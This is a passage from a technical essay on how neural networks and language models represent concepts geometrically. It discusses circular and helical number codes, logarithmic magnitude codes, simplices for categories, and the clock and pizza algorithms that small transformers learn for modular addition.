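Adding shorter circles widens the gap much faster than rearranging the points on one. Give each value a second circle of radius *r* on which the codes repeat every 10 values, and a further coordinate equal to *r* for even values and −*r* for odd ones. This last coordinate is a circle of period 2, flattened to two opposite points. The scores from the three parts add up, and so do the gaps, here in units of *r*²:

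| Distance between values | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 2 | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.19 | 2 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The hardest values to tell apart are now those ten apart, which coincide on both short circles. The gap between them is 0.19, about 97 times the smallest gap on the single circle. Part of the gain comes from longer codes, since three parts of radius *r* have three times the squared length of one. When the codes have equal length, the smallest gap is still 32 times as large. The new code uses five dimensions instead of two.

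The arrangement resembles decimal notation. The period-10 circle identifies the last digit, so the period-100 circle only has to establish which ten the number belongs to. The period-2 coordinate makes neighbouring numbers very easy to separate and lets a linear readout tell odd from even, but it does not widen the smallest gap.

A circle of period 100 also puts 99 next to 0, which is wrong for a quantity that doesn't wrap around. A straight line can replace that circle. Combined with circles of shorter period, the line forms a helix, which researchers have reported for numbers in language models.

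### Between one dimension and a hundred

A one-hot code for 100 values has a gap of 1 at unit length, but it takes 100 dimensions. Nearly perpendicular vectors, as in superposition, can take fewer dimensions, but perhaps only when there are many values. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, gives a formula for how many dimensions make random vectors nearly perpendicular with high probability. For 100 values and overlaps of at most a quarter, the formula gives about 1,000 dimensions. Random vectors may well need fewer dimensions than that, but the formula guarantees a saving over one-hot codes only beyond roughly 1,500 values.

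In both codes, small errors are also as harmful as large ones. Each code places 37 no closer to 38 than to 90, so a readout for 37 gets no signal from an estimate that is off by one.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single dimension is too few. If 150 character counts lie along a ray from the origin with a spacing of δ, the last code is 150 times as long as the first. On a circle with the same spacing between neighbours, every code is only about 24δ long. Codes on a ray are also harder to compare. A network can compare two codes by taking their inner product, but for one-dimensional codes this is the product of two numbers, which grows with either number and doesn't peak where they match.

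The compromise is a code in a few dimensions that gives nearby values similar vectors and distant values nearly unrelated ones. Gurnee and colleagues derive its shape for values around a closed loop. They start from an ideal pattern in which each vector's inner product is 1 with itself, high with its close neighbours and zero with all others. Representing this pattern exactly can take as many dimensions as there are values. The pattern is the same around every point on the loop, so it can be written as a sum of cosines of the distance between two values. The *k*-dimensional approximation with the smallest squared error keeps only the largest terms, which are those of lowest frequency when the peak is smooth.

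Take 100 values, five dimensions and a peak so narrow that the terms are nearly equal in size. Two values separated by the angle θ around the loop then have the similarity

$$s(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{5}\left(1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta\right)$$

The similarity falls from 1 to zero at a distance of 20 values, reaches −0.25 at 29, and rises to 0.2 at 50. This overshoot and rebound is called ringing in signal processing, and it appears whenever a sharp peak loses its high frequencies. The code consists of a constant and two circles. Each time the value goes around the loop, the code goes around one circle once and the other twice, so its path ripples.

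The same shape appears in a simple physical model. Gurnee and colleagues simulate 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts the six points on either side of it in the sequence and repels all the others, and friction lets the system settle. The points form a rippled loop, in which the similarity between points rebounds twice with distance along the loop. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions makes the loop bend more. On a sphere in three dimensions, the loop looks like the seam of a baseball.

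The simulation involves no task or training. Its ripples follow from assuming that codes have equal length and few dimensions, and that neighbours should be similar. The claim that rippled curves are optimal also depends on wanting neighbours to be similar. If the goal were to separate neighbours as widely as possible, low frequencies would be a poor choice. At unit length, the five-dimensional code above separates neighbours by only 0.004, while the smallest gap in a five-dimensional code with periods 100, 10 and 2 is 0.06.

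The best frequencies therefore depend on how much harm a small error does. When a network estimates how full a line of text is, confusing 37 with 38 does little harm, and a smooth code limits the effect of noise. In exact arithmetic, the same confusion gives a wrong answer. We would expect low frequencies for estimates and high frequencies for exact numbers.

Ripples alone don't guarantee that the network can calculate with the code. Gurnee and colleagues note that a typical curve from the physical model has no linear map that takes the code for each *x* to the code for *x* + 1. The version made of cosines has one, which rotates each circle by its own angle. A network that compares two counts at a fixed offset needs such a map, so the matrix argument for circles applies here too, even though a count doesn't wrap around.

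### Compressed magnitudes

Many quantities don't need the same resolution everywhere. The difference between 2 and 3 usually matters more than the difference between 902 and 903. People's perception follows this pattern, known as Weber's law: the smallest difference they notice is proportional to the size of the quantity. A logarithmic code has the same property. If *x* has the code (log *x*)*u*, then

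$$\log a - \log b = \log\frac{a}{b}$$

and a single threshold on the difference can test whether *a* exceeds *b* by 20 per cent. All of this fits on a straight line, so compression by itself is no reason for a curve.

Studies of compression in language models often can't show whether a representation is a line or a curve. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) took groups of numbers around successive powers of ten and projected the models' states onto the single direction in which they varied most. They then measured the factor by which each step between groups grew from the one before. This factor would be 10 if the numbers were evenly spaced and 1 if they were spaced logarithmically. It was between 0.54 and 1.33 in the six models, although in one of them the projection barely kept the numbers in order. The direction captured between 31 and 60 per cent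 of the variance, so much of the states' variation was in other directions.

A second projection in the same study does hint at a curve. When AlQuabeh and colleagues searched for directions that track the number itself, the factors ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. Points on a straight line keep the same relative spacing in every projection, so compressed spacing in one direction and nearly even spacing in another would imply a curve. The two projections mostly used different layers of each model, which weakens the inference.

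Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured distances between states without projecting them onto a line. In versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, these distances followed differences between the logarithms of the values much better than differences between the values themselves. This held for numbers, durations and lengths, at all 16 of the later layers tested. But states spaced logarithmically along an arc would also pass this test, since the straight-line distance between two points on an arc grows with their separation up to half a turn.

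The frequency of numbers in text may explain the logarithmic spacing. A system with limited capacity does best to represent common values more finely, and the best code is logarithmic if the frequency of *x* falls as 1/*x*. Cacioli counted about 6 million integers in web text and found that their frequency fell roughly as 1/*x*^0.77. The match is suggestive, but Cacioli didn't train models on other distributions to see whether the spacing would change. It is also unclear how much the models use this spacing. Shifting states along the magnitude direction affected comparisons 4.1 times as much as shifting them in random directions in early layers, but only 1.2 times as much in the later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest.

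Compression can reduce the need for a curve. Cacioli found that Llama needed a difference of about 20 per cent to compare quantities reliably. At that resolution, the range from 1 to 1,000 contains only about 38 distinguishable steps. Telling 999 from 1,000 is much harder, because they are separated by only about one part in 6,900 of the length of a logarithmic line. A network that needs such fine distinctions has to bend the line or add shorter periods, and compression then determines how the values are spaced along the curve. If the numbers 1 to 100 are spaced logarithmically over half a turn, 1 and 2 are 27 degrees apart, while 99 and 100 are only 0.4 degrees apart. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is both bent and compressed, with the features along it responding to wider ranges as the count grows.

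### Unfolding the line when needed

A network could also keep the quantity on a line and let a nonlinear layer pick out single values when it needs them. One ReLU neuron can't respond to 37 alone, but three can do so together. Yang and colleagues give a recipe that, for whole numbers, amounts to

$$B_c(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-c+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-c-1)$$

This equals 1 at *x* = *c* and 0 at every other whole number. Neighbouring values can share neurons, so 102 neurons are enough for all the values from 0 to 99. In related constructions, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) uses two small ReLU networks in sequence to detect whether a number lies in a given interval, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a single transformer layer can record whether two numbers are equal.

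These constructions show that fine discrimination does not require a curve. One can still make the weaker argument that a curve is more efficient, because unfolding has drawbacks. If neighbouring values are a distance δ apart on the line, the recipe needs output weights of 1/δ and −2/δ, which magnify any noise in the activations along with the signal. Unfolding also cannot restore a distinction that noise has already erased, and a line confined to a given radius packs its values more tightly than a circle of that radius.

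Unfolding also happens among the hidden neurons of a single layer, where the rest of the network has no access to the result. This matters most for attention heads, which copy information between positions in a text. A head sets how much it attends to each candidate position by taking the inner product of a query vector from the current position with a key vector from the candidate. Both vectors are linear functions of the activations, so no ReLU is applied between the stored code and the comparison.

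Yang and colleagues describe a way for a head to find position *q* using only two-dimensional queries and keys, which they credit to Pablo Barceló and colleagues. The query is (*q*, 1) and the key for position *j* is (2*j*, −*j*²), so the score 2*qj* − *j*² is highest at *j* = *q* by at least 1. The query can be built from a position on a line and a constant, but the keys lie on a parabola, so an earlier part of the network has to supply *j*². A feed-forward layer could compute *j*² from a position on a line, but it would then write a curve into the activations that the head reads.

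The pressure toward a curve thus depends on which parts of the network use the quantity. A line is enough if the network only needs a threshold, or if one feed-forward layer makes a single decision about one value. A curve helps when several attention heads have to match the quantity against many possible values, because the network can build the curve once and every head can read it directly.

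## Why most discrete or independent concepts create no such pressure

A language model mostly has to represent facts such as that a text is in French, that a noun is plural or that a dog is a poodle. It rarely has to do modular addition with a concept or compare it with a hundred neighbouring values. For most such concepts, a single direction is therefore enough for later layers to use.

### Yes-or-no properties and orderings

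A later layer uses a yes-or-no property by adding a fixed amount to its sums when the property holds. At the output, for example, a language model gives each word *y* the score *l* · *g*(*y*), where *l* is the model's final state and *g*(*y*) is the word's vector. The word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) represents a property such as "is an animal" by a vector whose inner product with *g*(*y*) is a constant *b* for every animal word and zero for every other word.

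Adding α times this vector to *l* multiplies the odds of "cat" against "car" by $e^{\alpha b}$. The odds of "cat" against "dog" stay the same, as do those of "car" against "flower". One direction is therefore enough to represent the property, and multiplying by −1 negates it.

To decide which of two ordered values is greater, a network needs only to represent them along a line and apply a threshold to their difference. It may still arrange the values along a curve. Engels and colleagues cite work by Hanna and colleagues that found a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 in GPT-2 but found no causal role for it.

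### Unrelated categories

Suppose a network has learned facts about 120 dog breeds, and the facts follow no pattern across breeds. The network then has to look up each breed's facts separately. A linear readout can assign any list of 120 values to the breeds only if no breed's code lies in the flat space through the other codes. Codes arranged like this are the corners of a simplex, which generalizes a triangle to *k* corners in *k* − 1 dimensions. A circle would be a poor code here, because a linear readout that is high for one breed would also be high for its neighbours on the circle.

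Park and colleagues reach the simplex through probabilities. They prove that *k* categories form a (*k* − 1)-dimensional simplex if the model can produce every possible probability distribution over them. The case of one word per category shows why. The log-odds of category *i* against category 0 are

$$\log\frac{P_i}{P_0} = l\cdot(g_i - g_0)$$

and these *k* − 1 numbers can vary freely only if the *k* − 1 difference vectors are linearly independent.

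This requirement is stronger than letting every candidate score highest, which a polygon can do. If four candidates sit at the corners of a square centred on the origin and the output has no biases, each can score highest. But the probabilities at one pair of opposite corners always have the same product as those at the other pair, so the model can't split its probability between two opposite corners and leave almost none for the other two.

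A simplex is a mixture, like the one-hot code, even when it has many dimensions. For each corner, even if the simplex is lopsided, some weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant equals 1 at that corner and 0 at all the others. The weighted sum is also the linear readout for the breed at that corner, so "is a poodle" is an ordinary one-dimensional feature.

Park and colleagues claimed in the first version of their paper, from 2024, that simple categorical concepts are represented as simplices. The published abstract calls them polytopes, a broader class of shapes with flat sides. This matters here because the heptagon formed by the seven weekdays is a polytope but not a simplex.

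### Hierarchies of categories

Some categories contain others, which further constrains their vectors. Changing a text's subject from a mammal to a bird should not change the probability that the subject is an animal. Park and colleagues prove that if concept vectors work this way, the difference between the bird and mammal vectors is perpendicular to the animal vector. The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. Mammals, birds, fish and reptiles can then form a tetrahedron in three dimensions, and the contrast between plants and animals takes one more dimension perpendicular to those, so the hierarchy adds dimensions but still breaks up into simplices.

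Park and colleagues tested this on the word vectors of Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of words arranged by meaning. They measured angles after whitening the vectors, which rescales them to have equal variance in every direction. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, found the same simplices and right angles for five categories of random objects, and even for untrained word vectors. Two random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.02.

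Right angles can also result from how one computes the concept vectors. Suppose all words have vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to each other, and a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors. For a category of three words, the average has squared length 1/3 and its inner product with each member is also 1/3, so the difference between any member and the category is perpendicular to the category, whichever three words one picks.

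Park agreed in a reply that the original experiments lacked baselines, and described new experiments. Arbitrary sets of words gave right angles when the larger set contained the smaller. When the team estimated the two vectors from different words, the right angles remained for real hierarchies but not for arbitrary sets.

The right angles for real hierarchies therefore reflect something the model learned. The simplices are much weaker evidence of learning, because a modest number of points in 2,048 dimensions almost always forms one. This fits the prediction of no special pressure, since a simplex doesn't need the kind of explanation that seven or twelve points close to a single plane would.

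*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) traces the geometry to how often words appear near one another. Nava and Wyart found that a normalized measure of co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. In their fit for organisms, each step multiplies the measure by about 0.29. If the inner products of word vectors match this measure, the cosine is about 0.08 between "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart, and about 0.007 between "bird" and "tree", which are four steps apart.

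Nava and Wyart prove that such vectors separate broad branches along their strongest directions and finer branches along weaker ones. They found this order in word2vec, a simple model that learns only from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B. The fitted curve also reproduces the nearly right angles between parent and child concepts. So those angles don't prove that the model represents concepts this way so that one can change without affecting another.

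But directions for categories do affect what models output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied the intermediate layers of four models. They learned linear maps from entities such as "Osaka" to parents such as "Japan", and derived a direction for each parent. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the right parent for 52 to 93 per cent of test entities, depending on the domain. Subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's made the new parent more probable than the old one in 35 to 67 per cent of cases. For example, the edit made Japan more probable than India for the city of Silvassa, but did not make tennis more probable than basketball for LeBron James.

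The subspaces that carried this information had about 150 to 250 dimensions. This does not by itself show that the representations are irreducible, because a domain with hundreds of categories needs many directions.

Representing each concept as a fixed direction is still an approximation. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured how changing the prompt shifts the states for about 1,000 words. The strongest direction accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance in these shifts. A word's state therefore varies in many ways that its category vector does not capture, but this variation may consist of many separate one-dimensional features.

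### Independent quantities

Latitude and longitude are separable if they are independent and the network uses them separately. Deciding whether a town is north of Paris takes only latitude, and estimating its local time takes mostly longitude. Even squared distance on a flat map, which uses both coordinates, is a sum of one term for each, so separate sets of neurons can handle the north–south and east–west differences.

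Naming the region that contains a place is harder. A single threshold on latitude and longitude divides the map along a straight line, which can't isolate Colorado from the states around it. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, searched Llama 2 7B for functions of location that a linear readout can recover. Suitable combinations of the 32 best functions each responded mainly to one region, many of them US states. The representation of place is therefore more than two independent lines, as one would expect if later layers have to match places to states. Modell tested causal effects for a similar representation of release dates, but not for place.

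Rotating the map would also join the two coordinates, because each new coordinate is a weighted sum of both old ones.

### When discrete concepts become exceptions

Weekdays and dog breeds are both discrete, but adding days permutes the weekdays, which requires a rotation if the network adds with fixed matrices. Dog breeds have no comparable operation. Three values are too few to distinguish these cases by shape, because a three-value simplex and three evenly spaced points on a circle form the same triangle. With four values, unrelated concepts form a tetrahedron, while a cycle can form a square.

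Similarity between values can also distort how a discrete concept is represented. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that three related languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. These shapes are roughly perpendicular to the direction for the language family, but the distances within them reflect how similar the languages are. If similarity varies in a regular pattern, a few dimensions can account for most of the differences between values.

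Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show this for the months of the year in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the interval between them. From this symmetry, they prove that word2vec-style vectors vary as sines and cosines of the time of year. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially and slowly over a cycle of many values, the variance at frequency *n* is proportional to 1/*n*². The circle at frequency 1 then holds about 61 per cent of the variance, and the circle at frequency 2 about 15 per cent. With all frequencies included, the vectors still form a simplex, but a very uneven one that looks like a circle in the two directions with the most variance.

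The circle of months persisted at moderate embedding dimensions even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words also vary with the season, so the calendar can still shape the month vectors through them. By contrast, weakly correlated discrete attributes, such as royalty and gender, are separable. Each attribute adds its own vector, so the word vectors form parallelograms.

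Word2vec never adds months, so learning to add them can't explain why it represents them in a circle. A theory based on operations therefore predicts which shapes a computation favours, but not every shape that appears. One could count predicting nearby words as the operation, since months with similar effects on those words benefit from similar codes, but one would also need to specify how the predictions vary across a concept's values. Otherwise the theory would exclude no concepts, because every concept in a language model helps to predict words.

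Uncertainty creates another exception. A network that represents with certainty which of three states holds can use the corners of a triangle as its codes, but if it represents a probability for each state, the codes can fill the interior. The probabilities constrain one another because they must sum to one, and beliefs spread evenly over the triangle are neither separable nor a mixture. With only two states, a single probability is enough. Engels and colleagues cite a small transformer that tracks hidden states as a clear case of a necessary multidimensional feature.

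With more than two states, the pressure depends on whether the hidden state can change between observations. If it is fixed, the network can keep a separate running score for each state and add new evidence to each score separately. If it can change, the new probability of each state is a weighted sum of the old probabilities of all the states, so the network has to update the probabilities together.

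The same seven weekdays can therefore lead to different predictions:

| What the network does with the day | What is enough |
|---|---|
| Checks whether it is a weekend | One direction |
| Looks up unrelated facts about each day | Seven separate directions |
| Adds days with fixed matrices | A circle |
| Updates its beliefs about which day it is | Points throughout a six-dimensional simplex |

The representation the theory predicts depends on the operation, not on whether the concept is discrete or continuous. Weekdays are discrete in every row, while a continuous quantity such as temperature needs only a line if the network just compares it with a threshold.

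### Splitting a feature into single directions

Engels and colleagues accept the objection that any multidimensional feature is also a collection of one-dimensional ones, and describe their hypothesis as a stricter version of the one-dimensional one. For example, each of the two coordinates of a point on a circle can be called a feature. Describing a simplex this way loses little, because each direction corresponds to a category and later layers can read that direction by itself.

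For a circle, the choice of directions is arbitrary. Modell notes that the one-dimensional functions describing a curved representation are defined only up to rotation.

Splitting the circle into separate coordinates also hides which combinations of values can occur. In the clock example, 9 o'clock has the code (0, −1). Someone who treats the coordinates as separate features might set the first to 1 and leave the second unchanged. The result, (1, −1), lies off the circle, at the angle for half past ten and with an intensity 41 per cent too high.

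A sparse autoencoder has a related difficulty representing a circle. Two dictionary directions can span the circle's plane, but most points would then need both, and training penalizes using more directions than necessary. Engels and colleagues therefore expect the dictionary to contain many similar directions for one circle. Each direction can detect a particular day or hour well, but a list of them doesn't show how they are arranged around the circle.

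The main drawback of giving each hour its own direction is that the computation becomes harder to describe. In the plane, adding five hours is a single rotation. With separate directions, it becomes twelve connections, such as 9 to 2 and 10 to 3, and an analyst has to work out that they all express the same rotation.

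## Small networks trained on modular and group arithmetic

Small networks offer a direct test of these arguments. A researcher can train one on a single operation, such as addition modulo 113, run it on every possible input and inspect every weight. Each number is an arbitrary symbol with a random initial code, so 4 starts no closer to 5 than to 90. If the trained codes lie on a circle, the network must have developed it by learning the sums, possibly with help from the architecture and training settings.

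Ziming Liu and colleagues reported such circles in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a trained network computes with them.

### A transformer that adds modulo 113

The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It read two numbers and an equals sign, and had to output the sum modulo 113. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized these within about 1,400 passes through the training set, but did poorly on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

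The codes for the numbers had 128 dimensions, enough for a circle at each of the 56 frequencies. After training, only six frequencies had notable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The numbers therefore lay on five circles in ten dimensions.

Attention can supply the products of coordinates that adding angles requires. Each head outputs a weighted average of the two codes, $E_a$ and $E_b$. If the weights are ½ + *x* and ½ − *x*, the output is

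$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) + x\,(E_a - E_b)$$

In two of the heads, *x* is approximately a constant times cos(*wa* + θ) − cos(*wb* + θ), where *w* = 2π*f*/113 for some frequency *f*. The second term therefore contains products of a coordinate of *a* and a coordinate of *b*. The other two heads mainly strengthen the codes.

Weighted sums of the neurons' activations give cos *w*(*a* + *b*) and sin *w*(*a* + *b*) at each of the five frequencies. The output layer uses these to compute each candidate's cosine score at each frequency, then adds the five scores. These five cosines account for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. The wrong answers that score almost as high as the correct one differ between frequencies. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the correct one, but −0.99 at frequency 35.

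Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network depends on these circles. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70 per cent, so the remainder was noise. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. Four more networks with different random starts used the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

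The networks first memorized the training pairs. The circular solution grew gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low, and the networks generalized when weight decay removed the memorized answers. Without weight decay or some other regularization, they never generalized, which is consistent with the theorems that link single frequencies to small weights.

Other variants give similar results. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) observed grokking in networks that add two to five numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that networks whose weights can take only two or three values tend to learn similar Fourier-based algorithms, with more noise.

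### The clock and the pizza

If attention always gives both numbers equal weight, *x* is zero and only the average of the two codes is left. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained such a network on addition modulo 59. It still learned circular codes and added correctly, without multiplying coordinates in the attention layer. They called its method the pizza and the method in Nanda's network the clock.

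The average of two points on a circle is their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. For points at angles α and β, the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\; \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint of the two codes lies in the direction of half the sum of their angles, or in the opposite direction if the cosine of half their difference is negative. On a 12-hour clock, the codes for 9 and 5 are at 270° and 150°, so their midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), at 210° and half the radius. The midpoint for 7 + 7 is also at 210°, and the one for 1 + 1 is at 30°, directly opposite. All three sums come to 2 o'clock. Each answer therefore has its own line through the centre, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the pizza.

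The network then has to double the angle, so that both ends of a line give the same answer. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. For 9 + 5, the simplest version of the recipe gives the point (0.18, 0.35). Its angle is 63° where the exact answer is 60°, so 2 o'clock is still the nearest hour. Trained networks use a more elaborate version of the same idea. A candidate at angle γ gets a score of about

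$$\left|\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$$

The first factor is the pizza algorithm's weakness. The hours 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also the centre, so the midpoint alone can't distinguish the first sum, 2 o'clock, from the second, 4 o'clock. On a cycle of odd length no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get low scores. Extra circles help because two numbers nearly opposite at one frequency can be close together at another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the codes to a single circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

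The same factor distinguishes the two methods, because the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs in a pizza but not in a clock. With the codes reduced to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. A second test compares how the scores respond to small changes in each code. In a pizza, only the average of the two codes matters, so changing either one has the same effect. The two responses had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with learned attention.

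Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set somewhere between constant and learned. Among those with circular codes, the usual method switched sharply from pizza to clock as the learned share increased. In wider networks, the switch came at a larger learned share. Some networks in between may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

A circle in the input codes therefore doesn't show which method a network uses. The argument for rotations assumed that one fixed matrix adds *k* to a code. That assumption holds for the input codes in both methods and for the final sines and cosines in a clock. It fails for the pizza's midpoints because, when *a* increases by *k*, a midpoint's movement depends on which two numbers it came from, so no single matrix can move all the midpoints correctly.

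The squaring networks in the theorems also implement the pizza algorithm if each neuron uses the same phase for both inputs. Squaring the sum of the two input waves gives a factor of 1 + cos(α − β) in place of the absolute value. Summing the resulting scores over all frequencies gives exactly the formula that He and colleagues proved, with its false peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*.

### A disc, a torus and a dispute

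Researchers disagree about whether trained networks ever use the clock. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded one of Zhong's clock networks and one of the pizza networks. In each, they examined the ReLU inputs of a group of neurons tuned to the same frequency. In both networks, two directions captured more than 99 per cent of the variance in these inputs, and the points filled the disc of midpoints, whereas a clock would have put them on a circle.

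They explain the disc by the neurons' phases. Suppose each neuron receives one wave from each number, cos(α + φ) + cos(β + ψ). If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the inputs depend only on the midpoint and occupy two dimensions. If the two phases are unrelated, the inputs occupy four dimensions and form a torus, a surface shaped like that of a doughnut:

$$(\cos\alpha,\ \sin\alpha,\ \cos\beta,\ \sin\beta)$$

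Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the phases by training hundreds of networks and recording which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. If a neuron's two phases are equal, that pair has *a* = *b*. The pairs clustered around *a* = *b* in networks with learned attention, networks with constant attention, and networks that added the two codes. Networks that received the two codes side by side learned the torus.

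The disc and the torus both have an intrinsic dimension of two, but they differ under the statistical definition of irreducibility. The torus is separable because *a* and *b* are independent and each has its own circle. The disc is not separable, because its points form a nearly round cloud, and the coordinates of a round cloud are independent only if the cloud is Gaussian.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. Their theorem cannot establish this, since it assumes that neurons receive no products of the two codes. The support comes from the measured phases and variance, which are strong evidence about the neurons' inputs. Zhong's tests concern the final scores and how they respond to each code, and the networks differ in both. Both sets of results could be right, because learned attention adds a product term to the midpoint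 without removing the midpoint. A small product term would hardly change the shape of the cloud, but later weights could amplify that term.

They agree about the output. In networks with two or three layers, a circle usually replaces the disc in later layers, and the scores form a ring. Even if every network starts with midpoints, it ends with a code that gives each sum its own angle.

### Which circles, and how many

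A 512-neuron ReLU network that He and colleagues trained on arithmetic modulo 23 used all 11 frequencies, as the theorems for one-hot inputs predict, but Nanda's networks used at most five of 56.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of frequencies a network learns depends on its depth and how its inputs are encoded. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned all the frequencies. Either adding layers or letting the network learn its own codes for the numbers reduced this to a few, and their number grew only as the logarithm of the modulus. With so few frequencies, the codes trace visible circles.

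McCracken and colleagues prove a bound that explains why a few frequencies are enough to put the correct answer clearly ahead. For a modulus of 113, four frequencies drawn at random have at least an even chance of putting it more than 0.4 ahead of every other answer, out of a maximum score of 4. With one frequency, the lead is 0.0015. Networks that use a single frequency exist but are rare. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why training settles on a few frequencies in one case and on every frequency in the other.

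Some networks appear to use no circles. Zhong and colleagues classed only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers as circular, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The codes in the other networks formed lines or more complicated curves. Non-circular codes were more common when attention was close to constant. These percentages probably understate the share of networks that use Fourier features, because the test required each of the four strongest directions in the codes to follow a nearly pure cosine. If one direction mixed two frequencies equally, the network scored at most 0.875, below the threshold of 0.995. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular solutions for later study.

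The frequencies a network learns are arbitrary when the modulus is prime. Multiplying every number by 2, for example, rearranges the numbers but leaves every sum true, so a network with random initial codes is equally likely to learn frequency 1 or frequency 14. At frequency 14 modulo 113, numbers next to each other on the circle differ by 8.

A network that learned the weekdays only from adding days would be equally likely to use frequency 1, 2 or 3. At frequency 2, Monday would sit between Thursday and Friday on the circle. The weekday circles in language models run in calendar order (frequency 1), which suggests that they come from something other than adding days, such as the patterns of word use that give the months their circle in word2vec. Adding days could still strengthen an existing circle, since training tends to pick up the strongest frequency first.

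In small networks, training on modular addition can turn random codes into circles, given enough repetition and some pressure to keep weights small. These experiments don't test whether the same would happen in a model whose codes already have structure from text and serve many other tasks.

### Multiplication and polynomials

Multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime is also addition around a cycle. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, multiplying them adds the exponents and gives 3⁵, which is 5. A circle therefore suits multiplication too, provided the numbers are arranged around it in order of their exponents.

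*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) analysed trained weights with the numbers in their ordinary order. For addition, the weights concentrated on a few frequencies as the networks progressed towards generalization. For multiplication, a better sign of progress was that the weights became mostly sines or mostly cosines.

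A circle of exponents would produce this pattern. Multiplying by −1 is half a turn around that circle. Modulo 7, for example, −1 equals 3³, which is three of the circle's six steps. Half a turn leaves a coordinate unchanged if its frequency is even, so *x* and −*x* have the same value, as they do for a cosine. If the frequency is odd, the coordinate changes sign, as a sine does. Analysing the weights in ordinary number order would then show many frequencies, but only sines or only cosines in each coordinate.

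Some polynomials also reduce to addition. To compute *a*² + *b*², a network can place each number at the point on the circle for its square, then add as before. *x* and −*x* therefore share a point. Furuta and colleagues point out that some operations have no analytical algorithm, which makes it hard to work out exactly how a network computes them.

### Permutations: irreps or cosets

For operations that don't commute, the theory predicts codes with more than two dimensions. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to compose permutations of five objects. They proposed that the network converts each permutation into its matrix in an irrep, multiplies the two matrices, and scores each candidate answer with the trace formula.

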